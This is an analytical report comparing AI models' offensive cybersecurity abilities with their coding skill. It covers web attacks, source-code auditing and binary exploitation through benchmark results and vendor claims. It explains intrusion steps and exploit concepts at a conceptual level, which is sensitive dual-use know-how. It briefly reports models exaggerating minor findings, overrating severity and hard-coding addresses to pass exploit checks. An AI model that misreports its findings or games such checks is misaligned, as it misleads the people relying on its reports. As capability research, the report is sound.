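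Coding benchmarks rarely test this kind of search. A SWE-bench task supplies a repository and an issue report describing what is wrong. The model still has to find the faulty lines, but it can read all the code and knows that a fault exists. The Level 1 web hint helps in a similar way, though the model still can't see the code. A model could therefore score very well on coding benchmarks and still be poor at open search. The 50% missed share doesn't by itself show a gap between hacking and coding, because the same model might also overlook many bugs in ordinary software if it had no issue reports. AgentCyberRange also has no human completion times, so its results can't be converted into a horizon ratio.

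### Small budgets and impatience

Perhaps the models could find these entry points but ran out of steps or gave up too soon. The web budget was tight. The 15 applications have about seven listed flaws each, which leaves around 20 steps per flaw for exploring, testing and writing the exploit. One application has 16 flaws, which leaves about nine steps for each. A location hint supplies knowledge but also saves steps, so part of its benefit may come from leaving more steps for exploitation.

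GPT-5.5's success also fell with depth, the number of interactions needed to reach the vulnerable page from the home page, from 35% of flaws found at depth two to 11% at depth six. Deeper pages take more steps to reach, so the cause may be a limited budget, a lack of skill at following an application's workflow, or both. Conventional scanners have long had the same trouble. *WebMaze* (2026) explains that they follow links and fill in forms but often fail to reach parts of a site that require several steps in order. Developers are still building special tools for this, such as the crawler in *SpiderSapien* (2026), which uses a language model to complete forms. All six models in AgentCyberRange had a tool for guessing hidden addresses, but only GPT-5.5 visibly used it.

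Repeated runs provide a better test of the budget explanation. GPT-5.5 exploited 31 of the web flaws (28.2%) at least once in three unhinted runs, compared with 16.1% in an average run. It found only 17 of the 31 in more than one run, so luck played a large part and more searching does help. But three runs with the location hint reached 47.3%, so tripling the effort reduced the missed share from 50% to 40%. For the other systems, the missed share fell by 4 to 20 percentage points. One long run might do better than three short ones, because the model could build on what it had already explored.

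Harnesses that keep a model working for longer have had modest success. On the university network, Codex with GPT-5 stopped in under 20 minutes and made four valid findings. ARTEMIS with the same model worked for ten hours and made six, which were more complex on average. The two harnesses differ in other ways too, but if stopping early were the main problem, we might expect a run some thirty times as long to find far more.

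Lin and colleagues also retested ARTEMIS on four flaws that people had found and it had missed. For each flaw, it got one attempt at each of five hint levels, with up to two hours per attempt. With fairly specific hints, it found the target in at least seven of 12 attempts, and it found each flaw at least once. With only the machine's address or general information, it succeeded in at most one of eight. It often reported a minor flaw on the right machine and moved on. A larger budget wouldn't fix this, because part of the skill is knowing when a machine is worth more effort. The best human testers tended to dig deeper after a first finding.

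Some misses had to do with the interface. ARTEMIS missed a serious flaw that eight of the ten professionals found in a remote-control tool, whose graphical interface it struggled to operate. But ARTEMIS, working from the command line, broke into an old server that every professional missed because their browsers would not load its outdated login page.

Larger budgets don't help equally on every security task. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) replayed completed runs as if each had stopped at a cost of $0.80, and found that spending more raised scores on Cybench, but very unevenly. On a defensive test, the systems that spent most didn't necessarily score highest. Neither test isolates open search, so the repeated runs in AgentCyberRange remain the best evidence on budgets. In those runs, both explanations seem partly right.

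Models have improved since GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra, for example, found its own route through AISI's Zero Energy range. But a model needs only one route to complete a range, so it can succeed while overlooking most of the weaknesses. Those oversights would count as failures in AgentCyberRange's web track.

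## Attacking web applications

Without hints, GPT-5.5 exploited only 16% of the listed web flaws in AgentCyberRange. Security researchers widely regard web applications as the area where autonomous AI attackers are strongest, and the best models solve most tasks in several web benchmarks. Much of the difference arises because models in a typical benchmark have to exploit one flaw in a prepared application, while in AgentCyberRange they have to exploit every flaw they can find in a real one.

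### One attempt, step by step

Suppose the intruder at Calder Freight has found the parcel-tracking site. To break in, the intruder first maps the application by opening an account, visiting every page and noting what input each page accepts, much as a web developer would when taking over an unfamiliar site.

The next step is to form a hypothesis. The site looks up parcel numbers, so it probably puts each number into a database query, and a careless programmer may have let visitors change the query itself. Developers often write such queries but seldom ask how a stranger could abuse one.

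The intruder then probes the site with an unusual parcel number, chosen so that the reply will differ if the hypothesis is right. Scripting the request is routine web development. Interpreting the reply is like ordinary debugging, except that the intruder has neither the site's code nor its error logs. A database error would support the hypothesis, but "parcel not found" could mean either that the site is safe or that the probe was poorly chosen.

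Finally, the intruder confirms the effect by making the site return something it should never reveal. Developers also test how a site behaves, but they know in advance what the right behaviour is. The intruder has to work that out from outside, so confirming an effect, like choosing a hypothesis, depends more on a security tester's judgement than on web development skill.

### Results on prepared tasks and live targets

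*CVE-Bench* (2025) contains 40 publicly known flaws in web applications, including WordPress and several AI tools. Each task includes a running copy of the application and has a reference exploit, which shows that the task can be solved. A model either gets a description of the flaw or has to find it unaided, a setting the benchmark calls "zero-day" although all 40 flaws are public. Every flaw has a severity score of at least 9.0 out of 10. Scores that high usually go to flaws that let a stranger do serious damage, and rarely to flaws that let one customer see another's invoice.

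In March 2025, the best systems exploited at most 12.5% of these flaws. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on a subset of 34 of the 40 tasks. The remaining failures amount to three or four tasks, too few to tell newer models apart.

The 90% figure doesn't apply to AI models in general. *CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models on a later version of CVE-Bench, using a deliberately minimal harness adapted from a software engineering harness. The best of them, Kimi-K2.5, exploited 18% of the flaws unaided in a single attempt. The models, harnesses and benchmark versions all differ between the two results, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from the models.

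XBOW, a company that sells automated penetration testing, published its own benchmark of 104 web tasks. It reported in August 2024 that its system solved 85% of them, as did the most experienced of five professional testers, who had 40 hours. The other four testers solved at most 59%. The next section, on code auditing, covers XBOW's test of Claude Mythos Preview.

XBOW has also entered its system in bug-bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders to report vulnerabilities. In June 2025 it announced that the system had reached first place on the US leaderboard of HackerOne, a platform for such programmes, after submitting about 1,060 reports. XBOW's staff reviewed the reports before submission. The ranking is good evidence that the system can find flaws that nobody planted in live websites. It is weaker evidence of reliability, because a leaderboard rewards volume and does not count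 the sites where the system found nothing.

*Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, by Irregular and the cloud security company Wiz, measured the cost of using AI models to solve ten challenges that imitated real flaws. Most of those flaws had earned their finders between $2,000 and $27,500. Three 2025 models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved the same nine challenges. Each success cost under $1 on six of them and between $1 and $10 on the other three, which the models solved in 30% to 60% of runs.

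Difficulty mattered much more in Hack The Box's *Benchmarking LLMs for cybersecurity* (2026). Hack The Box, which sells hacking practice and AI testing, gave ten models ten web challenges, with ten attempts at each and at most 100 turns per attempt. Most models were nearly perfect on the easy challenges and did much worse on the medium ones. Gemini 3 Pro solved two of the hard challenges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved one in only one of its ten attempts, and the other eight models solved none. Models often ran out of turns on the hard challenges, which explains some of these failures, and refusal training sometimes made them hesitate.

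Lin and colleagues ran their comparison on a university network with no planted flaws. ARTEMIS came second with nine valid vulnerabilities, and 82% of its reports were valid. But the network included servers and remote-control tools as well as websites, so the result doesn't measure web skill alone.

### Testing the usual explanations

Websites communicate in text, which models can read and write directly, and models can extract a lot from it. In one challenge from Wiz Research and Irregular, an agent recognised the software behind a site from the format of a generic error page and found the flag within six steps. The use of text is often given as the reason web attacks would be easier for models than other kinds of attack, but it can't explain a difference, because source code and command lines are text too.

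A second explanation is that wrong guesses have minor consequences and get an immediate response. Happe and Cito (2025), in *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing*, argue that a model's false beliefs do less harm here than in other software work because they serve as hypotheses to test with the next probe. They describe their explanations as speculation, based partly on one author's 13 years as a penetration tester.

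The CVE-Bench results from Fan and colleagues provide a partial test. If guesses take little effort and are informative, more attempts should help. The table shows the share of flaws each model exploited in one attempt and in at least one of 16 independent attempts.

| Model | Unaided, 1 attempt | Unaided, 16 attempts | With description, 1 attempt | With description, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
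| Kimi-K2.5 | 18.3% | 20.0% | 26.1% | 37.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13.4% | 17.5% | 15.8% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 13.0% | 15.0% | 16.9% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 14.7% | 15.0% | 16.8% | 27.5% |

Sixteen attempts raised the scores by 11 to 14 percentage points when the model had a description of the flaw, but by about 4 points at most when it did not.

The replies are also less informative than the explanation requires. A failed exploit may produce only a dropped connection, and a well-defended service may not reply at all. Fan and colleagues built a system that diagnosed each failed attempt and revised its instructions and tools before trying again. With at most 16 attempts per flaw, it exploited 25% to 37.5% of the flaws unaided, so the models had been getting useful information from their failures but not using it well.

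Web flaws also fall into well-documented classes. Happe and Cito think much of penetration testing consists of recognising patterns, such as a version number with a known flaw or an error message that suggests a particular attack. Sites built with the same framework often have similar flaws. But they also say web applications vary more than company networks, since over 90% of the thousand largest companies use the same Microsoft system to manage logins. If familiar patterns were models' main advantage in attacking web applications, models should be even better at attacking company networks. Fan and colleagues add that targets can require different tools and reasoning even when their flaws belong to the same class.

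Models can also draw on a large supply of public code and write-ups. According to Happe and Cito, published solutions to hacking challenges set out reasoning and commands step by step, much like the records developers use to train models. They cite an earlier benchmark, AutoPenBench, on which models solved challenges when similar ones were well documented. Software engineering has plenty of public material too, so this should help models with both. Because solutions are public, scores on public web benchmarks should be treated with caution. XBOW's bug-bounty reports and GPT-5.5's zero-day in ComfyUI are better evidence that models can go beyond published answers.

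The last explanation is that success is easy to check. Fan and colleagues contrast a single check, such as whether a flag matches, with the test suites that coding tasks need, which take work to write and can still miss errors. An evaluator who has planted a flag can rely on that single check, but a model attacking a real site has no flag to look for. Wiz Research and Irregular found that without a clear signal of success, models reported more false positives and exaggerated minor findings. Easy checking therefore helps models more on benchmarks than in attacks on real websites.

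### Flaws that look like normal behaviour

*Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web* (August 2025) breaks down the results of its system, MAPTA, on XBOW's benchmark by type of flaw.

| Type of flaw | What goes wrong | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Server-side request forgery | The server fetches data on the attacker's behalf | 100% |
| Misconfiguration | The owner has left something exposed | 100% |
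| Template injection | The software that builds the page runs the visitor's input | 85% |
| SQL injection, ordinary | The database runs the visitor's input and the site shows the result | 83% |
| Broken authorisation | A user can do what only others should | 83% |
| Command injection | The operating system runs the visitor's input | 75% |
| Cross-site scripting | The site runs an attacker's script in other visitors' browsers | 57% |
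| Broken authentication | The login or session check fails | 33% |
| SQL injection, blind | As in ordinary SQL injection, but the site never shows the result | 0% |

The contrast between the two kinds of SQL injection fits the idea that models struggle when feedback is poor. In the blind kind, the attacker must infer the database's answer from side effects, such as how long the site takes to reply. Some types probably include only a few tasks, so the lowest percentages are rough. The weakness isn't permanent, since the self-revising system from Fan and colleagues solved a blind SQL injection challenge that only 4.1% of 1,096 human teams had solved. Its first version missed the telltale signal, but a version three revisions later found it.

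MAPTA's 83% on the 29 broken authorisation tasks is surprising, because models are supposed to find it difficult to judge what a user should be allowed to do. Suppose a Calder customer changes the number in a web address and sees another firm's invoice. The page loads normally. This is a serious flaw if the two firms are unrelated, but it may be intended if one owns the other. In a benchmark, a user who obtains the flag has always gone somewhere forbidden. The 83% therefore shows that MAPTA could get past access controls, but not that it could recognise when one was missing on a real site.

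Category names add to the confusion. *BountyBench* (2025), a benchmark of flaws from real bug bounties, uses the ten risk categories of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes web security guidance. It lists 13 flaws under broken access control. Five are path traversal, in which an attacker uses a crafted file name to reach files outside the permitted folder. Only two have a more specific label that refers to access control or authorisation. A model could do well in this category without being able to work out who should be allowed to do what.

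Business-logic flaws raise a similar problem, because each request is valid and only the combination is wrong. A Calder customer might get a refund for a late delivery, then cancel the delivery and be refunded again. Spotting this requires knowing how the business is supposed to work. In *CTFExplorer* (2026), models attacking several web targets reported mostly access-control and injection flaws and few cases of insecure design, the OWASP category closest to business logic. This only hints at a weakness, because the benchmark sorted the reports by keyword and the mix also depends on which flaws the targets contained. Models can exploit some logic flaws when there is a flag to find. One of the nine challenges they solved for Wiz Research and Irregular involved faulty session logic.

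Many access-control flaws can only be found with two accounts, one to create a private record and another to try to open it. A model has to keep the two logins separate and remember which account owns which record. None of the benchmarks discussed here reports a separate score for such attacks, so the common belief that models are bad at them remains largely untested.

*HackWorld* (2025) tested the use of graphical interfaces more directly by giving vulnerable web applications to computer-use agents, which are models that work through screenshots, mouse clicks and typing. The agents exploited fewer than 12% of the applications. They also had trouble planning multi-step attacks and using security tools, so the interface alone doesn't explain the low score. The models are also a year old, and ARTEMIS's trouble with a graphical remote-control tool dates from the same period.

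### AgentCyberRange by type of flaw

If models were weak mainly at access control and logic, AgentCyberRange might have produced low scores simply by including many such flaws. The mix of flaws rules this out. Liu and colleagues sort the 110 flaws into 17 types, which fall into five broad groups:

| Group | Types and number of flaws | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Input that the application or a browser runs or interprets | SQL injection 19, cross-site scripting 14, expression injection 9, XML external entities 5, command injection 4, JNDI injection 2, template injection 1 | 54 |
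| Access control and login | Access to other users' data 13, access to higher-level functions 4, authentication bypass 4, weak passwords 6 | 27 |
| File handling | Reading 5, uploading 5, deleting 3, writing 1 | 14 |
| Server-side request forgery | 12 | 12 |
| Information disclosure | 3 | 3 |

In an average run without hints, GPT-5.5 missed about 92 flaws. The access control and login group contains only 27 flaws, so at least 65 of the misses were in other groups. Those groups include several types of flaw that MAPTA, an older system, usually exploited on XBOW's tasks.

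Liu and colleagues don't report a success rate for each type, but they do report that the 31 flaws GPT-5.5 exploited over its three unhinted runs covered 13 of the 17 types.

GPT-5.5 exploited 28% of the flaws, but those 31 flaws were spread over 12 of the 15 applications, so it exploited at least one flaw in 80% of the applications. The 80% is closer to what benchmarks with one flaw per task measure, and it is also close to scores on those benchmarks. The comparison is loose, because the 80% comes from three runs and counts minor flaws, whereas CVE-Bench includes only critical ones. The 80% matters more to an intruder, who needs only one way in, while a company that wants a complete list of its weaknesses would look to the 28%.

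Coding benchmarks usually test one change at a time, so the fairest comparison is with web attack tasks that have one target and one goal. On those tasks, the strongest models show no obvious lag behind their coding ability.

Prepared tasks also limit where a model has to look. Wiz Research and Irregular tested the effect of this by pointing the models at the whole domain that hosted their challenges instead of at one challenge at a time. The models no longer found all nine of the same flaws, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. The models jumped between sites and tested superficial problems, while the human tester narrowed the search after finding something promising.

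Agents can also fail by searching too narrowly. In one real incident, Wiz gave an agent three directories found on a company's server. The agent spent an hour and about 500 tool calls attacking them with sophisticated techniques and found nothing. A human investigator then searched the server again with a much longer list of likely addresses and, within about five minutes, found an exposed administration page that still accepted its default password. The investigator had the advantage of watching the agent fail first, and the agent had started from someone else's incomplete search. But the decisive step was questioning that starting point, which a benchmark task with a correctly chosen target never requires.

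## Auditing source code for vulnerabilities

At Calder Freight, the intruder had to guess from outside how the parcel-tracking site built its database queries. An auditor with the site's source code can read the code that builds them. Auditing is therefore closer to everyday programming than attacking a live website is, so it should be the offensive subskill most likely to keep up with coding ability.

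### What an auditor does

An auditor first works out what the code does, as any engineer does before changing an unfamiliar program. The auditor then traces untrusted input, which is anything a stranger can supply, such as a parcel number, to every place where the program uses it. Engineers also trace data when they debug, but they start from a symptom, whereas an auditor has none and may be reading code that has no flaw.

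The harder part is identifying an assumption in the code that an attacker could break. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes an example the model found in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. FFmpeg divides each video frame into numbered slices, and it used the number 65,535 to mark parts of the picture that belonged to no slice. An attacker can make a frame with so many slices that a real one gets that number, which causes the program to write outside the memory it should use. Ordinary videos have only a handful of slices per frame, so testing whether FFmpeg plays them correctly would not expose the flaw, and an auditor has to work out what unusual video would. The flaw dates from 2010 and had been missed by both human reviewers and *fuzzers*, tools that feed a program millions of random inputs.

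Next, the auditor builds an input that passes the program's earlier checks and triggers the flaw, to show that an attacker can reach it. Building this input is much like writing a test that reproduces a bug. The auditor also has to reject false alarms. A missing check does no harm if another part of the program makes the same check, or if only administrators can run the code. Reviewers of ordinary code make similar judgements, but they rarely assume that a user is trying to bypass the checks.

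A model that writes working code does not necessarily write secure code. In tests at the security company Endor Labs, Compagna (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra's code worked on 82.1% of tasks but passed the security checks on only 34.1%. Auditing needs separate tests because a model may still recognise flaws in someone else's code that it would introduce in its own.

### Reproducing known flaws

Several AI developers report scores on *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi et al., 2025), a set of 1,507 known flaws from 188 open-source projects. The median project has over 1,000 files and nearly 400,000 lines of code. A model gets the unpatched code and a short description of the flaw, and it must produce an input that crashes the unpatched program but not the patched one. The flaws are errors in how C and C++ programs handle memory. The success check is very reliable because the test program is built with a *sanitizer*,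 a set of checks that stops the program with an error report when it misuses memory.

Wang and colleagues measured a best score of 22.0%, with a limit of 100 steps per flaw. By June 2026, OpenAI was reporting 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, which refuses fewer security requests than the standard GPT-5.5. The other recent scores below come from Epoch AI, The Decoder and Wizwand's *Security Analysis on CyberGym*, a page that collects benchmark results.

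| Model | Score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, without extended reasoning | 17.9% | Wang and colleagues, 2025 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort, 300 of the flaws | 22.0% | Wang and colleagues, 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.6% | Wizwand, February 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74% | Epoch AI, June 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.8% | The Decoder, June 2026 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 83.8% | The Decoder, June 2026 |
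| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 85.6% | OpenAI, June 2026 |

Better models account for only part of this rise. Wizwand also lists a score of 60.2% for GPT-5 at medium effort in a harness called SageAgent, almost three times what Wang and colleagues measured for the same model at high effort. Models apparently already had some of this ability in 2025, and better harnesses let them use it.

In 2025, training models to fix reported bugs did little by itself to improve their auditing. Three open models that their developers had tuned for SWE-bench each solved at most 2.0% of the tasks in CyberGym. These models were small, so coding and auditing ability may still be related in stronger ones.

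CyberGym also leaves out much of an audit, because the description usually gives the flaw's type, cause and approximate location. When Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 only the code, it reproduced 3.5% of the flaws, compared with about 9.4% with the description. It therefore failed to find about 63% of the flaws it could reproduce with the description, by the missed-share formula from the section on reconnaissance. That figure overstates how often it would fail in an audit, because a model got no credit for crashing the program through a different flaw. When Wang and colleagues let models look for any flaw in the latest versions of 431 projects, GPT-4.1 found seven zero-days and GPT-5 found 22.

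CyberGym now has little room left to distinguish between models. Epoch AI found that about 5% of its descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, and it suspects that the instructions don't make clear enough that only the described flaw counts. If any crash counts, the best models succeed more than 95% of the time. OpenAI left CyberGym out of the results it published for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

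### How many flaws models miss

*Recall* is the share of a program's flaws that an auditor finds, and *precision* is the share of the auditor's reports that are correct. Recall is harder to measure because nobody knows how many flaws a real program contains.

XBOW avoids this problem by freezing open-source web applications at versions with known flaws. A model passes only if it demonstrates the flaw's effect within 80 actions. Ziegler (2026), in *Mythos for Offensive Security*, reports that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Claude Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when both models also had the source code. The larger gap with source code suggests that reading code is a particular strength of Mythos Preview.

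However, losing the live site hurt performance more than losing the code did, even though every flaw in the set is visible in the code. Without the site, a model can't see how the application responds, so it has more trouble confirming a suspected flaw. XBOW, which sells tests of live sites, has an interest in this finding. Ziegler also reports that Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 was smaller than its lead over Opus 4.6, and that at equal cost it was not the best model on the benchmark.

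Recall was much lower in a test of one kind of access-control flaw, the kind that let a Calder customer open another firm's invoice. For Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026), reviewers had checked 275 possible cases in four codebases by hand and judged 144 of them real. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, then measured how many of the 144 each model found:

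| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.5% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 83.3% | 29.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.0% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.0% | 23.5% |
| Claude Mythos | 80.0% | 13.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.9% | 6.7% |

Mythos's low recall is hard to compare with that of the other models because it ran in Anthropic's own Claude Security harness, which looks for many kinds of flaw at once, and because Semgrep used a different method to match Mythos's reports to the list of flaws. Neither difference applied to the other models, yet the best of them still missed over 60% of the flaws.

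Harnesses made an even larger difference than models. GPT-5.6 Sol's recall varied by a factor of 6.5 across three of them, and Semgrep's own harness, which selects the code a model reads, reached 72.2%. This is again a vendor's result for its own product. If it holds up, models can recognise many more of these flaws than they find, and part of the problem is getting to the vulnerable code, just as GPT-5.5 often failed to reach the vulnerable page on the web track of AgentCyberRange.

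### Mythos Preview in open-source code

The largest body of evidence on precision comes from Anthropic's own search. Carlini and colleagues had the model rate every file in a project from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting bug. A separate copy then examined each promising file, running the program to check for suspected bugs, and a final copy read each report and filtered out trivial bugs. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and produced dozens of findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that let a stranger crash the machine remotely.

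By May 2026, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview had produced 23,019 candidate flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects. Project Glasswing is the programme through which Anthropic gives selected organisations access to the model to secure their software. Anthropic (2026) also runs a public dashboard, which covers its other models too. On 2 November 2026 it showed these totals:

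| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 (94.2% of those reviewed) |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Maintainer replied | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The 94.2% probably overstates the precision of the whole set. Anthropic sends the more severe candidates for review first, and the software company Echo warned that the reviewed findings were unlikely to be a random sample, as Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports. The firms' count of real flaws also includes bugs that someone had already reported or that the maintainers are unlikely to fix.

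The number of reports that maintainers confirmed is less clear, because a reply may be a rejection and 3,225 of the reports went out without any outside review. The 629 patches amount to 12% of the reports. This is a minimum for the share confirmed, because volunteers need time to write patches and some have asked Anthropic to slow down. In June, Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that the small number of patches was suspicious and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details. Anthropic now publishes details of each flaw once its disclosure period ends.

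Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of its findings. In September, Garrity counted 202 fixed findings and 245 withdrawn ones in it, and questioned the claimed precision (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). The comparison is weaker than it looks, because an entry also counts as withdrawn if someone edits its details and so creates a new entry (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026). However, according to the same page, many reported findings duplicated Anthropic's other findings, which is why three of the November totals were lower than October's.

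Precision depends heavily on whether the model can check its own work. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 memory flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox, and all were real because a sanitizer had confirmed each one. No such tool exists for access-control flaws, and in Semgrep's test about a fifth of the reports from most models were wrong. The worst result comes from curl, a data-transfer library whose maintainers received five reports from Mythos Preview. They accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability, another was an ordinary bug, and three were false alarms. Other AI tools had already scanned curl, and false alarms make up more of the reports when few real flaws remain.

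Models also misjudge how serious a flaw is. Garrity found that, among findings rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Help Net Security describes a flaw in the workflow software Temporal that the model rated critical. The maintainers rated it low because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential, and the source code may not show who holds one. However, contractors who reviewed 198 early reports for Anthropic agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases.

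### Epoch AI's review

In June 2026, Epoch AI examined the public evidence on whether Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's abilities. It found a clear advance in building exploits but was much less sure of an advance in finding flaws. In May, the number of high and critical vulnerabilities published by 21 large organisations was 262% above its 2025 average. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in usage credits, so the organisations may have searched much harder. Epoch AI also cites the startup AISLE, which claims that even some small open models recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it among a thousand files, so AISLE's claim is weaker evidence against such an advance than the result from curl, where earlier tools seem to have found nearly everything first.

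Two results help answer the spending question because they hold the number of attempts or actions constant. Carlini and colleagues gave several Claude models one run on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in the two mildest of five categories, more than twice as many as Opus 4.6. In the most serious category, full control of the program, it succeeded ten times and Opus 4.6 never did. XBOW also fixed the number of actions when it measured a 42% reduction in misses. Mythos Preview therefore finds more per attempt, although each attempt costs more. Its gain in discovery was still modest compared with its gain in exploitation, as Epoch AI concluded.

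Epoch AI also thought Mythos Preview ranked flaws by severity better than earlier models did. The maintainers' later ratings show that people need to check its rankings, though earlier models may have been even worse. Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* adds that the number of findings and their severity rankings varied by up to 30% between runs.

### Auditing a cloud system

Many vulnerabilities lie in configuration, the settings that determine who can access which machine or file. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week search of a test copy of the institute's research platform. Engineers had defined the platform's cloud infrastructure in Python, so a model could read the configuration as ordinary source code. The imagined attacker started with a normal researcher's access and tried to reach other people's data.

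Having the model read the code produced the most reports of high or critical flaws, and also the most noise. Some of the reported flaws were tradeoffs AISI had made deliberately, and others were harmless because of protections elsewhere in the code that the model had not checked. Only the engineers who knew the system best could tell these from real flaws, so this method took the most human time even though it was the easiest to start.

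As with XBOW's web applications, AISI had better results when a model could also test its suspicions on the live system, either by itself or with a researcher approving each step, than when it could only read the code. In both arrangements, models found a way for an ordinary user to reach other users' work by combining five separate steps. One model found it for under £150. AISI's engineers could follow the route once shown it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

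### Whether auditing has kept pace with coding

The most direct comparison between auditing and general coding uses SEC-bench Pro, which The Decoder describes as a test of long-term vulnerability discovery. OpenAI's reported scores rose from 79.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 85.4% for GPT-6 Astra, which cut the failure rate by about 30%. Between the same two models, the failure rate on coding tests fell by 33% on Terminal-Bench, 10% on the longer version of FrontierCode and 5% on DeepSWE. Auditing therefore improved about as much as Terminal-Bench, the coding test with the largest improvement. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and OpenAI ran the tests on its own models.

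This, the rise in CyberGym scores, and the confirmed flaws in heavily tested software such as Firefox and OpenBSD are good evidence that models' ability to find memory errors has kept up with their coding ability. The evidence is weaker for flaws that depend on what a system's owner meant to allow. Models missed most of the access-control flaws in Semgrep's test, and in AISI's cloud they treated deliberate choices as mistakes. Their ability to find such flaws probably lags behind their coding ability, but the size of the lag is unknown because no coding test of matched difficulty exists.

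## Reverse engineering and binary exploitation

Attackers often have no source code to audit. Suppose the server that the intruder controls at Calder Freight also runs a label-printing service from an outside supplier, and Calder has only the compiled program, or *binary*. If the service runs with administrative rights, the intruder could gain those rights by taking it over. The intruder would have to work out what the program does, which is reverse engineering, and then use a flaw in it to take control, which is binary exploitation. Both skills are further from everyday programming than auditing is, so it would be less surprising if models were worse at them than at coding.

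### What compilation removes

A compiler translates source code into processor instructions and drops most of what makes the source readable. A function that the programmer called "check label size" may survive only as an address in memory. Types disappear too, so an analyst has to infer from what the instructions do with a set of bytes whether it is a length, a date or a customer number. The compiler turns loops and conditions into jumps between addresses. It also rearranges the program to make it faster, for example by copying a short function into every place that uses it.

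Decompilers convert machine code back into something like source code, but the types are guesses and the original names are lost. Coding experience helps once the analyst has labelled enough functions, because the task is then much like reading an unfamiliar program. It helps less with working out what the first few functions are for.

### What an exploit has to get right

In C and C++, the programmer has to keep each piece of data inside the memory reserved for it. Suppose the label service reserves 64 bytes for a customer's address and copies in whatever the customer sends. A longer address overwrites the adjacent data, which usually just crashes the program. To gain control, an intruder has to know what that data is at that moment, which depends on everything the program has stored and released so far, and replace it with bytes that make the program do something useful to the intruder.

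Modern systems add protections that make this harder. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes several. A *stack canary* is a secret value placed beside important data so that the program can detect an overwrite. *Address space layout randomisation* (ASLR) puts code and data at unpredictable addresses. A *sandbox* confines one component, such as the part of a browser that runs a page's scripts, so that taking over that component doesn't give access to the rest of the machine. Exploit developers therefore work in stages. They might first find a way to read memory they shouldn't, use it to find an address, then find a way to write to memory, and finally run their own code.

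An exploit that is wrong by one byte may crash the program just as a completely wrong one would. An exploit that worked once may also fail the next time because the addresses have changed. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested for this by changing the memory layout between rounds. It found 429 submissions in which a model had hard-coded an address, and none earned credit.

### A fast rise in 2026

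Exploitation was among the weakest areas for the models of 2024 and early 2025, both on Cybench and in Google DeepMind's tests, partly because of the choice of tasks. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the strongest models of February 2026 could still barely write exploits, even with most defences turned off. That changed two months later with Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, where the researchers work.

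The Decoder reports that by spring 2026, average success rates on AISI's hardest CTFs, its "expert" tasks, were 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. The difference between the first two is within the margin of error. The tasks also cover cryptography and malware, so the averages don't measure binary work alone.

GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to solve a reverse-engineering problem that AISI thought might take a human expert about 12 hours, Digital Today reports. That is about 70 times as fast, but a single task can't establish a time horizon, and a model can read machine code far faster than a person. AISI warns that human time is an inexact guide to difficulty for models, because they easily complete some tasks that people find hard and struggle with some that people do quickly.

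### ExploitGym

ExploitGym tests whether models can turn a known vulnerability into a working attack. It contains 898 real vulnerabilities, all since patched, in ordinary programs such as FFmpeg, in V8 (Chrome's JavaScript engine) and in the Linux kernel. Each model got the source code, the compiled program, a description of the vulnerability and an input that triggers it. The model then had one two-hour attempt to run code with rights it shouldn't have and read a hidden flag.

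Wang and colleagues first ran the tests with the standard protections off. They also used the developers' access programmes for security researchers, which remove the filters on attack requests but not the models' refusal training. They then repeated the successful tasks with the standard protections on.

| Model | Ordinary programs (520) | V8 (185) | Linux kernel (193) | Total (898) | Solved again with protections on |
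|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
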